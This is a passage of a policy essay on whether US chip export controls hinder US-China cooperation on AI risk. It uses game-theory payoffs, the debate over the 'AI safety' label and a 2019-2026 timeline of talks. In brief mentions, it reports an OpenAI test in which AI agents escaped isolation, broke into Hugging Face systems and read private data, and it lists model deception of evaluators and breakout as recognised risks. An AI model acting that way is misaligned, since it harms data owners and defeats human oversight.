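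The controls seem to be partly defensive and partly competitive. If Chinese officials were simply misreading a defensive policy, Washington could win back some confidence by explaining its rules and keeping them narrow. But to the extent that American officials do want to keep China behind, Chinese officials have understood them correctly, and explanations will not help. Washington would then have to change the policy, or the two governments would have to find ways to cooperate without much trust.

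### A stag hunt with numbers

Jervis uses a story from Rousseau to show how distrust can prevent cooperation that everyone wants. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay. A hunter who says he doubts the others makes cooperation less likely, because they have more reason to think he will leave.

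Babic and Wong, who teach at the University of Hong Kong, think the AI competition is more like a stag hunt than a race. For them, the stag is partly preventing dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how chip controls could affect such a bargain. Suppose the United States and China are each deciding whether to hold back from a dangerous line of AI development. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. A country that goes ahead gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is greater than 3/4.

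| Illustrative case | Chance that the partner keeps faith | Payoff if betrayed | Average value of holding back | Value of going alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new chip controls | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 3 |
| After new chip controls | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 3 |
| After new chip controls, with verification | 0.6 | 2 | 3.2 | 3 |

In the second case, the controls have lowered each side's estimate of the chance that the other will keep its word from 0.8 to 0.6, and cooperation fails even though AI is just as dangerous as before. Cooperation could also fail if only China's estimate fell. American officials who saw that China no longer expected them to keep their word would expect China to go ahead, and so would go ahead themselves.

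Verification changes the result in the third case even if neither country trusts the other more. If inspectors or monitoring built into the chips reveal a breach early, the country that held back has time to respond and gets 2 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 3 when *p* is greater than 1/2.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, writing about superintelligence, give each country 10 for joint restraint, 2 for going ahead alone, 1 when both race and 0 for being betrayed. With these numbers the threshold is only 1/9, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would make no difference. They value joint restraint so highly because they think a race could lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy in the winning country. The harm that chip controls do through distrust therefore depends on how close the two governments already are to the threshold,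 which nobody has measured.

Katzke and Futerman also show why fear of AI may not be enough to stop a race. In their example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it, even though they accept that it could cause human extinction.

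A lead in chips also affects how much assurance each country needs before signing an agreement. Jervis argues that a state can trust others more easily if it could withstand being cheated. With far more computing power than China, the United States might withstand a broken agreement fairly well, so it would need less assurance. Supporters of the controls could cite this as an argument for them. But Jervis adds that the power that makes a state safe also lets it exploit others, which makes them more apprehensive. China would have more to lose from an American breach and would want more assurance, but the controls would have given it less.

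### Monitoring in place of trust

In a stag hunt, each country prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. If each would rather get ahead while the other holds back, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve the problem. A government that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by cheating, at least if the game is played only once.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this harsher game to a pause in frontier AI development by the United States and China. A country gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, both race. With monitoring, a country that cheats may be caught in time, in which case both race and it gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is about 32 per cent, cheating yields an average of roughly 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68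 × 3.2, or 2.5. That is no better than keeping the agreement, so neither government has to believe in the other's good intentions.

Expectations still matter under Gan's result. A country that cheats at this level of monitoring still has a 68 per cent chance of success, so a cautious government would want much more monitoring. Even with monitoring, both countries may race if each expects the other to. In Gan's main example, the two countries plan a 36-month pause, but after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than they are willing to pay. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which shortens the time a secret project needs to catch up.

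Gan's model has implications for export controls, though Gan does not study them. A country that is six months behind the leader and has much less computing power needs 12 months to catch up during a pause. With equal computing power it needs only 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement that both countries would find worthwhile. Controls that keep China short of chips could therefore make a pause easier to police. But a bigger lead may also persuade Washington that it would do well in a race. If the leader expects to win 60 per cent of the control at stake instead of half, the agreement lasts only about three months. Gan chose the model's payoffs and growth rates for illustration, so these figures show only that a chip lead can either help or hinder an agreement.

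### Interest instead of trust

Participants in the unofficial talks have a simpler objection to the second premise. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has held a track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference, that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Both countries fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for biological weapons or hacking, and that they themselves will stumble into a war. Xiao describes trust as a precondition in Chinese diplomacy, yet he represents the Tsinghua side of this dialogue and had just appeared on stage with Edelman as his Chinese counterpart.

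The dialogue began before the chip controls of October 2022 and has continued through every later round. That is good evidence that controls do not stop experts from talking. But its participants naturally believe in its value, and they risk little by attending. Edelman says that governments have "total deniability" about its results. In the stag hunt, this is like raising the payoff for being betrayed from 0 to 2.9. A country would then cooperate even if it saw only a 1 in 11 chance that the other would too.

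Edelman compares the talks to those of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow sometimes discussed serious dangers despite their hostility. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. While this embargo was in force, the two governments agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, and in 1984, when relations were very bad, to add fax machines to their hotline.

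RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a more technical example, US cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States was safer if the Soviets had firm control of their weapons. RAND adds that a record of contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. The Cold War therefore supports building trust through practical work, and Xiao cites it to make this point in her May article.

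The Cold War record also shows that a government can deny technology to a rival while working with it on safety, which is evidence against the claim that export controls make such work impossible. It is weaker evidence that the controls do no harm. Soviet leaders had lived with the embargo since the early Cold War, so they learned little about American aims from its continuation, whereas Washington has changed its chip rules repeatedly since 2022. Cold War safety measures also revealed little about the weapons themselves. A warning about an accident, for example, would not help a rival build a better missile. But testers who look for dangerous abilities in a frontier AI model are examining the technology that the two countries are competing over.

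### From talks to sensitive results

A defender of the second premise can therefore accept that mutual interest keeps people talking but doubt that it will persuade them to hand over sensitive results. Recent work on nuclear security gives this reply some support. In 2016 the United States and China jointly opened a centre near Beijing to improve the protection of nuclear materials. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, strategic competition has since derailed the official work. Experts from the two countries still meet, and they met at the centre in July 2026.

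Scientists had more success when they already knew each other. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese nuclear experts that built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists. It ran from 2014 to 2020 and included work on preventing nuclear and radiological terrorism. These cases fit Xiao's idea of a minimum level of confidence, but they offer little evidence about chip controls, because NTI blames strategic competition in general and the Stanford programme ended before the United States issued its first broad chip rules.

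Openness can also reveal more than the host intends. Hecker says that Harold Agnew, another former head of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. The invitation grew out of contacts he had made when Chinese scientists toured American laboratories in 1978. Agnew told his hosts he was interested in geology, and they let him take some rock samples. He gave them to American specialists who wanted to know what kind of ground the Chinese were testing in. The visit required some trust, and it also produced useful intelligence.

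Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they endanger its security. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. The trade-off also limits the Western approach that Xiao describes, because transparency can build trust only if a government can safely allow it.

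The same difficulty arises in AI safety. If testers report that a model is very good at finding software flaws, the warning is useful to military planners as well as safety researchers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui, McGurk and Mindermann, 2025) warns that joint research can expose sensitive information or help a rival build more dangerous systems. The paper suggests that research on verification and shared protocols may suit rivals better. RAND is more cautious and suggests that the United States might do best to avoid technical matters and concentrate on procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents.

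The second premise is too broad, because the four kinds of joint work need different amounts of trust. Crisis contact needs very little. Qi suggests that an emergency channel for military AI could carry just a few facts, such as when an incident happened, which sector it affected and whether someone might have faked the signals. Officials would use it to find out what was happening and leave blame for later. Incident notification needs only slightly more trust, and Washington and Moscow promised it to each other during the embargo. Red lines need more still, but verification can make up for some of the missing trust. The premise is most plausible for shared evaluation. A Chinese company that gives an American institute its results on hacking or biological risks has to trust the institute not to pass them to the officials who decide which companies to add to the Entity List.

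## The dispute over calling export controls AI safety

Some Western groups that want joint safety work with China also want to keep advanced chips out of the country. According to The Cairo Review essay, the idea of computing power as a strategic choke point first became popular among researchers on AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic supports both safety research and strict chip controls. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics calls it the most notable advocate of such controls in AI policy.

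Some people in these circles call the export controls a form of AI safety. Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks this label is wrong and does harm in China. Her complaint adds to the third premise because it concerns how Westerners talk about the controls as well as the controls themselves.

### Qian's complaint

Qian writes about technology in the United States and China. In *Bridge or Border*, she opposes forcing scientists to choose between the two countries, arguing that this would leave the world less able to withstand shared threats. Her essay on the label is *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. A newsletter writer who works on export controls answered it in Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, and the following account of Qian's argument comes from that reply.

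Qian describes AI researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that these colleagues supported the controls. She asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research. She explains the mistake with a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", which means that people's opinions depend on where they sit. Her central claim is that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who treat them as such set back safety work in China and elsewhere. She says these Americans offend the people they hope to work with, which makes it harder to engage them on other safety issues.

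The anecdotes show that the blunder happens, but not how often, or whether any project failed because of it. For the Chinese colleague, even discussing a request for help with chip controls could be risky as well as embarrassing, because a 2021 Chinese law forbids anyone to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations.

Some Western safety researchers have had similar worries. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, one complained to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, about the wording of a newsletter item on chips, because they feared that such messages could inflame a "them-vs-us mindset".

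### Silicon Ranch's reply

Silicon Ranch agrees that the researchers in Qian's anecdotes behaved foolishly, but blames a gap in their reasoning. They argue that everyone wants to avoid human extinction, that the spread of powerful AI makes extinction more likely, and that export controls limit the spread, so everyone should support the controls. They miss that the controls also determine who keeps the technology, dividing the world into "those with chips and those without". People who agree that fewer actors should have powerful AI may still disagree about which ones.

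A Chinese researcher might accept the whole safety argument and still oppose the controls. Suppose the controls reduced the chance of an AI accident from 10 to 8 per cent but raised the chance that the United States would use AI to dominate China from 10 to 20 per cent. An American might count only the first change, but a Chinese researcher would have good reason to count both.

The reply also says that supporters of the controls have different motives. Some care only about extinction, while others want to protect American business or see China as an enemy. Silicon Ranch's writer is somewhere in the middle, and hopes the controls will also hinder mass surveillance and "the protection of authoritarian regimes". The writer wants the term "AI safety" to cover human rights abuses too. That definition, whatever its merits, makes the label harder to defend in Beijing, because if weakening an authoritarian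 government is part of AI safety, Chinese officials are right to suspect that AI safety is partly directed at them.

Qian claims that controls get in the way of other safety work. Silicon Ranch answers that different institutions can do the two jobs. The US government and RAND work on controls, while METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, and Concordia AI lead the engagement. A Chinese company that distrusts the first group may still trust the second. Silicon Ranch says some engagement has succeeded while the controls were in force, for example on companies' safety frameworks. It also says Chinese companies can take precautions without Western help, and calls it condescending to think otherwise.

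This division of labour is not so tidy. RAND also studies engagement, and Concordia's head, Tse, called the controls a bottleneck. Governments find it even harder to keep the two roles apart. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the plan for talks on AI guardrails in May 2026 and said in the same interview that keeping the American lead over China was "of utmost importance".

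Silicon Ranch supports its position with a comparison to nuclear weapons. It argues that the best policy is to stop other countries from getting the bomb while helping them with reactor safety and waste disposal. It ranks prevention alone second and diplomacy without any firm restriction last, and it ranks the options for AI in the same order.

The Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union is a better comparison for the chip controls than nuclear nonproliferation, and nobody expected Soviet scientists to approve of it. The main restriction on the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire the bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, raises the treaty as a possible model for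 negotiating AI safety. China never agreed to the chip controls and got nothing in return for them. It also builds frontier models already, so its position is closer to that of a nuclear power than a country without the bomb.

The reply concedes that the controls slightly hinder engagement, and that trying to stop China from developing frontier models hinders it "unnecessarily", because current models seem well below the level that would be dangerous. Silicon Ranch would ban all chip sales but let Chinese companies rent plenty of cloud computing power, with some monitoring for dangerous uses. This is a little like the nuclear bargain, since China would get access in return for supervision. The remote-access rule of November 2026 instead restricted such access.

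Events in 2026 also made it harder to accept the claim that current models are not dangerous. Zheng (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, an article on how the two countries could prevent loss of control, describes an internal OpenAI test in which AI agents escaped their isolated environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and read private data. If Chinese models can soon do the same, the safety reason to limit them is stronger, and so is the reason to stay in contact with the people who build them.

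### Effect, intention and name

Qian and Silicon Ranch agree more than their titles suggest. Silicon Ranch calls her closing advice to researchers "fantastic" and also advises people who work on export controls to expect foreigners to disagree with them, learn about China as well as chips, live there if they can, and listen more than they talk.

The remaining disagreement is partly about a definition. Silicon Ranch calls anything that reduces the risk "safety", while Qian seems to reserve the word for work that people from any country could join. The exchange also conflates three questions: whether the controls reduce risk, whether the officials who write them intend them to, and whether calling them safety makes cooperation harder. A policy can reduce risk unintentionally, or fail to reduce it despite good intentions. A researcher could also be right that the controls make the world safer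 but still be unwise to say so at a meeting in Beijing.

Silicon Ranch relies mainly on the controls' effect, but it assumes that they limit the spread of dangerous AI and offers little evidence that they do. Chatham House gives a reason to doubt this, which is that developers increasingly improve their models through more efficient algorithms and better design. These need less computing power, so a chip shortage holds developers back less than it once did.

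The purpose of the controls is even less certain. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people had reached "very little agreement" on it. She thinks one reason is that hostility to China was among the few things American politicians could agree on, so they could support a policy that hurt China without deciding what it was for. The first broad controls also came out several weeks before ChatGPT, when few officials were thinking about losing control of AI. A report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party uses the language of strategic competition, treating China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment as a weakness that the United States "has not fully leveraged".

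The H200 sales do not fit a safety purpose well either. According to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each. Each company's allowance is nearly 100 times the threshold in the remote-access rule.

Washington has used export controls at least once in response to what an AI model could do. In June 2026 it briefly restricted two of Anthropic's models, reportedly because one of them, Mythos, made hacking easier. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that officials overestimated the danger. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* focuses more on the legal method, since officials applied rules designed for the transfer of particular items to a service that customers can reach from anywhere. In that case officials were reacting to a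 dangerous ability in an American product, whereas the chip rules depend on a chip's performance and where the buyer is based. The chip rules therefore give a Chinese reader much less reason to think that safety is the purpose.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation makes the problem worse because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American can call chip controls "national security" and accident prevention "AI safety", but both phrases contain *anquan* in Chinese. So if Western researchers stopped calling the controls AI safety, as Qian wants, the change would be clearer in English than in Chinese.

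The Chinese government also uses "AI safety" broadly. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) discusses standards from the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that has led on AI controls, and argues that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. Qian points out in *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* that the official AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 listed emotional dependence on chatbots above loss of control among its ethical risks, followed by challenges to the social order. Americans and Chinese officials can therefore each suspect the other side of using AI safety as a cover, for censorship in China's case and for containment in America's.

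The official Chinese meaning of "AI safety" has since moved closer to the one Western safety researchers use. According to Zheng, version 3.0 of the framework covers models that take resources without permission, deceive their evaluators or break out of isolation.

### Cai Cuihong's warning

On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out conditions for cooperation on AI in *Shared safety responsibility*, an article for China Daily. She calls for practical guardrails that China and the US would both build. She warns that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent as matters of national security. Such treatment makes unusual restrictions easier to defend. Xiao Qian and other Tsinghua scholars make similar complaints.

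Cai's list includes cloud services, which Washington restricted six months later, but not chips. She is also worried about the joint work itself, and says in the text on Fudan University's website that safety testing must not become a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data or core engineering details. She adds that China would not accept one country's test results as an international standard. She supports shared terms, compatible test formats and exchanges on methods. Concordia AI sums up her conditions as reciprocity, a limited scope and openness to other countries.

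Qian objects when Westerners call an existing restriction a safety measure, while Cai fears that genuine safety work will lead to new restrictions. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, is more suspicious of American motives. In East View Press's *AI for Good*, Li says that some Americans stretch the idea of national security to justify containment because open attempts to block technology attract little support.

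State media expressed the same fear before the government talks of September 2026. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg column, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. She also notes that when Xi called for human control of AI in July, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke concludes that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously, and that the task is to persuade them that AI safety "is not another name for holding China back".

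### How much the name costs

Chinese writers are mostly not hostile to warnings about AI from people who support the chip controls, which suggests that suspicion of the "AI safety" label is not doing great damage. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese media sources on four Western essays, including one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent supporter of the controls. About 85 per cent of the sources were neutral. One popular account on the messaging service WeChat called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

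The same study found that only 18 per cent of the sources on Amodei's essay mentioned competition between the two countries, and that one financial news service had published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph naming the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Many readers therefore read the safety argument without the politics. Their reaction shows that the argument appeals to Chinese audiences, but it doesn't show how they would respond if the same person also openly argued for chip controls.

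Some Chinese writers do connect safety warnings to American interests. Zheng accepts that American AI companies' warnings have a real basis, but notes that the companies keep racing and may also be using talk of safety to strengthen their competitive position. He adds that once people tie AI risk to US–China rivalry, technical questions easily become tests of political loyalty. He still recommends that the two countries work together on testing and emergency procedures.

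According to Thorbecke, Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the official dialogue took place in September. The number of papers might have grown faster without the label, but Qian's claim that the label hurts safety work in China needs more than anecdotal support. A fairer test would compare how Chinese laboratories respond to similar proposals from Western groups that campaign for chip controls and from groups that do not.

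Calling export controls AI safety probably does more harm in small meetings between researchers than in official talks. BIS justifies its chip rules mainly on national security grounds, and Beijing objected to them long before it heard anyone call them AI safety. Calling them something else would spare some Chinese scientists awkward requests but do little to reassure officials who have watched Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists. Those officials are more likely to care about Cai's demand for reciprocity. If American negotiators asked Chinese companies to report dangerous test results, for instance, officials in Beijing could check whether American companies had to report theirs.

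## What happened to the US–China talks on AI risk, 2019–2026

Comparing the dates of the talks and the chip rules gives a rough test of whether chip controls cut off dialogue between the two countries. Unofficial talks multiplied while Washington was tightening the rules. Official talks stopped for two years, but much else changed between the two governments in that time, so the controls may not be the reason.

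| Date | Chip rules and other friction | Talks on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | No broad chip controls yet | Brookings and CISS begin their dialogue |
| October 2022 | First broad chip controls | Brookings and CISS continue; no official AI talks exist |
| October–November 2023 | BIS extends the controls to Nvidia's slower chips | First IDAIS meeting; Biden and Xi agree to official talks |
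| March–May 2024 | Washington revokes some licences for sales to Huawei | IDAIS in Beijing; officials meet in Geneva |
| September–November 2024 | No major new chip rule | IDAIS in Venice; statement on nuclear weapons in Lima |
| December 2024–January 2025 | 140 additions to the Entity List; AI Diffusion Rule | No official talks |
| April–August 2025 | Washington stops H20 sales, then allows them | IDAIS in Shanghai; no official talks |
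| Late 2025–January 2026 | Washington allows H200 sales | No official talks |
| May 2026 | No major new chip rule | Trump and Xi agree to restart official talks |
| July 2026 | Quarrel over Kimi K3 and threats of sanctions | No official talks |
| September 2026 | No major new chip rule | Officials meet in New York; leaders agree on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

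### Unofficial talks

CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of their dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, or about two a year. The talks continued through the pandemic and two changes of US president.

Other forums appeared after the controls began. In a 2024 report, Concordia AI counted eight unofficial AI dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022, two of which focused on frontier AI safety. IDAIS first met in the same month that BIS closed the gap Nvidia had found in the original rules. The scientists at IDAIS asked for more in their later statements than in their first. In Venice in September 2024, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers for safety assurances and governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify.

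This contact continued in October 2026. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a delegation from Concordia AI briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters while the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The same month, Brookings hosted a discussion of practical steps for the official dialogue (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

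It is hard to tell whether the controls reduce this kind of contact, because interest in AI rose everywhere after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The number of meetings would probably have grown anyway, and might have grown faster without the controls. Some experts may also have met more often because their governments had stopped talking. And a count of forums leaves out the people who stay away. Xiao Qian wrote in September 2026 that contact between researchers was shrinking, even though the well-known dialogues were still going.

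### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Official talks on AI grew out of a November 2023 meeting near San Francisco, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss AI. BIS had widened the chip controls only four weeks earlier.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They produced no joint statement and no project, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI sector, which, according to Geopolitechs, include the export controls on chips. Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

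The Geneva protest is the best official evidence that the chip controls were a grievance in safety talks, since Chinese officials raised them directly with the Americans. But Beijing went ahead with the meeting despite two provocations. Washington had revoked licences for chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei a week earlier, and Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars on the day of the talks. Beijing also said it was interested in continuing the talks.

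One reason may be how China saw the meeting. Its foreign ministry's department for North America led the delegation, supported by the technical agencies. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which cooperation could steady the whole relationship. The American delegation, under the National Security Council and the State Department, was more concerned with specific risks. A government that wants talks for the sake of the wider relationship has a reason to tolerate a chip rule, but it might also drop the talks if that relationship broke down over something else.

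In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks, which never took place under Biden. But at a summit in Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI describes the statement as a product of the Geneva dialogue. The promise included no inspections or tests, and it was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Still, the two leaders made it while all the main chip controls of the previous two years were in force.

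### The two-year gap

Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, and the AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. From the dates alone, the controls look like a plausible cause of this gap.

Neither government seems to have said publicly that it was suspending the AI talks, or why. This is some evidence that the export controls were not the cause, because Beijing usually announces it when it closes a channel in protest. It cancelled military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. When BIS expanded the Entity List in December 2024, Beijing retaliated the next day with a trade restriction of its own, banning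 sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

The change of administration is a stronger explanation. Biden had about two months left in office after Lima, too little time to arrange much. Many people expected Trump to restart the talks, but Geopolitechs describes his government as "relatively lukewarm". Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In April the two countries raised their tariffs on each other above 100 per cent, which would have made almost any new dialogue difficult.

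In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for reviving the official US–China AI dialogue. In February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Concordia AI, which reports both remarks, cautions that such Chinese policy experts do not speak for the government. Even so, they were asking for talks while most of the chip controls were still in place, so the reluctance to hold them seems to have been mainly American.

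The controls could also have contributed by taking time away from other subjects. According to Geopolitechs, the two governments' AI negotiations in this period really centred on chips and computing power. Officials have limited time, and a dispute over which chips Nvidia may sell can take up time they could otherwise spend on loss of control. This could have happened even if the controls had offended nobody. But both governments chose the agenda, and in 2024 they had found time for both subjects.

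Washington also loosened its rules several times during the gap, dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and agreeing that summer to license the H20. If the controls had been the main obstacle, official talks should have recovered then, but the two governments did not agree to restart them until May 2026 and did not meet until that September. Defenders of the scholars' argument could reply that nobody in Beijing trusted these concessions, since Washington had stopped and restarted H20 sales within four months. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test, because almost any sequence of dates will fit if tightening does harm at once and loosening helps only after some unknown delay.

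### The restart and the summer quarrel

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, although Trump and Bessent had both talked about it on television. Neither government announced a safety pact or any specific measure. Concordia AI noted at the time that the Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

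Bessent was more enthusiastic about the planned talks than Trump. He ranked them among the three most important results of the visit, along with those on trade and investment. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start. In July, around the eight-week mark, the two countries quarrelled over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The United States alleged distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs, and threatened sanctions.

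This dispute over distillation may have delayed the talks, though a busy schedule of trade negotiations could also have delayed them. Distillation requires access to a rival's model, so the dispute would probably have arisen even if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted. Companies with plenty of computing power could actually make fuller use of what they copied.

Some people in Washington also pressed for the talks to go ahead. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes former officials who argued in July that safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect is a reason for hawkish US officials to support the talks without offering anything on chips, and for Chinese officials to be careful about what their delegation discloses.

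### What the governments agreed in September

The first official talks since Geneva took place in New York on 20 September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, mainly to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

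Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 talks, but the people who now discuss AI accidents also negotiate tariffs. This gives the Chinese side regular chances to bring up chips and ties the AI talks more closely to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. On AI, the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange in November and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

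The White House fact sheet contains the same two AI commitments but calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both countries had agreed to use this term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Both official accounts therefore confirm the incident channel, which had been one of the main aims of the unofficial talks. But Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to use it for, or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

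The governments had started with the kinds of joint work that need the least trust. They agreed in principle on incident notification and a form of crisis contact, but announced no shared evaluation of models and no new red lines. This is roughly what one would expect if mistrust limits cooperation. Another possible explanation is that neither leader wanted much more, as the two governments came close to agreeing that there should be no limits on AI development. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, recalls that Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed American AI executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

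After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), the account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the November session might cover. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told it that time was very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in the next round. They might begin by defining terms, such as what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The account also called for a framework that included more countries.

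Chips are not on this list. The same account had warned before the summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, so politeness about American policy is unlikely to explain the omission. It may reflect an assumption that negotiators would handle chips as a trade issue. Either way, the account presented the incident rules as useful in themselves and did not make them conditional on a concession.

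### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went a little further than the September texts, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a first step towards shared evaluation, although governments can exchange practices without sharing test results.

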